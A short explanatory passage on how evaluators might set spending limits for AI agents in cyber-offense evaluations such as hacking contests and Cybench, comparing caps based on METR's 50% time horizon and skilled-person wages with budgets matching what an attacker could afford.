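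One way to choose a cap is by human working time. Petrov and Volkov used the 50% time horizon, a measure from METR, an organisation that tests AI models. It is the human working time of tasks that the AI completes half the time. In the harder hacking contest, the horizon was about one hour for a typical participant. The contest timed participants from opening a task to submitting the flag, so the times could include breaks and excluded people who never finished.

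An evaluator could base spending limits on how long each task takes a skilled person. If that person costs $100 an hour, an AI might get $100 for a one-hour task and about $2,500 for the 25-hour task in Cybench. These limits would be fair for a company choosing between hiring a person and using an AI. They may be too low for a safety evaluation, because a criminal may be unable to hire a skilled person at any normal wage, or may want to attack many systems at once. There, the budget should match what the attacker could afford, and the evaluator should check that the agent spent it before concluding that more money wouldn't help.
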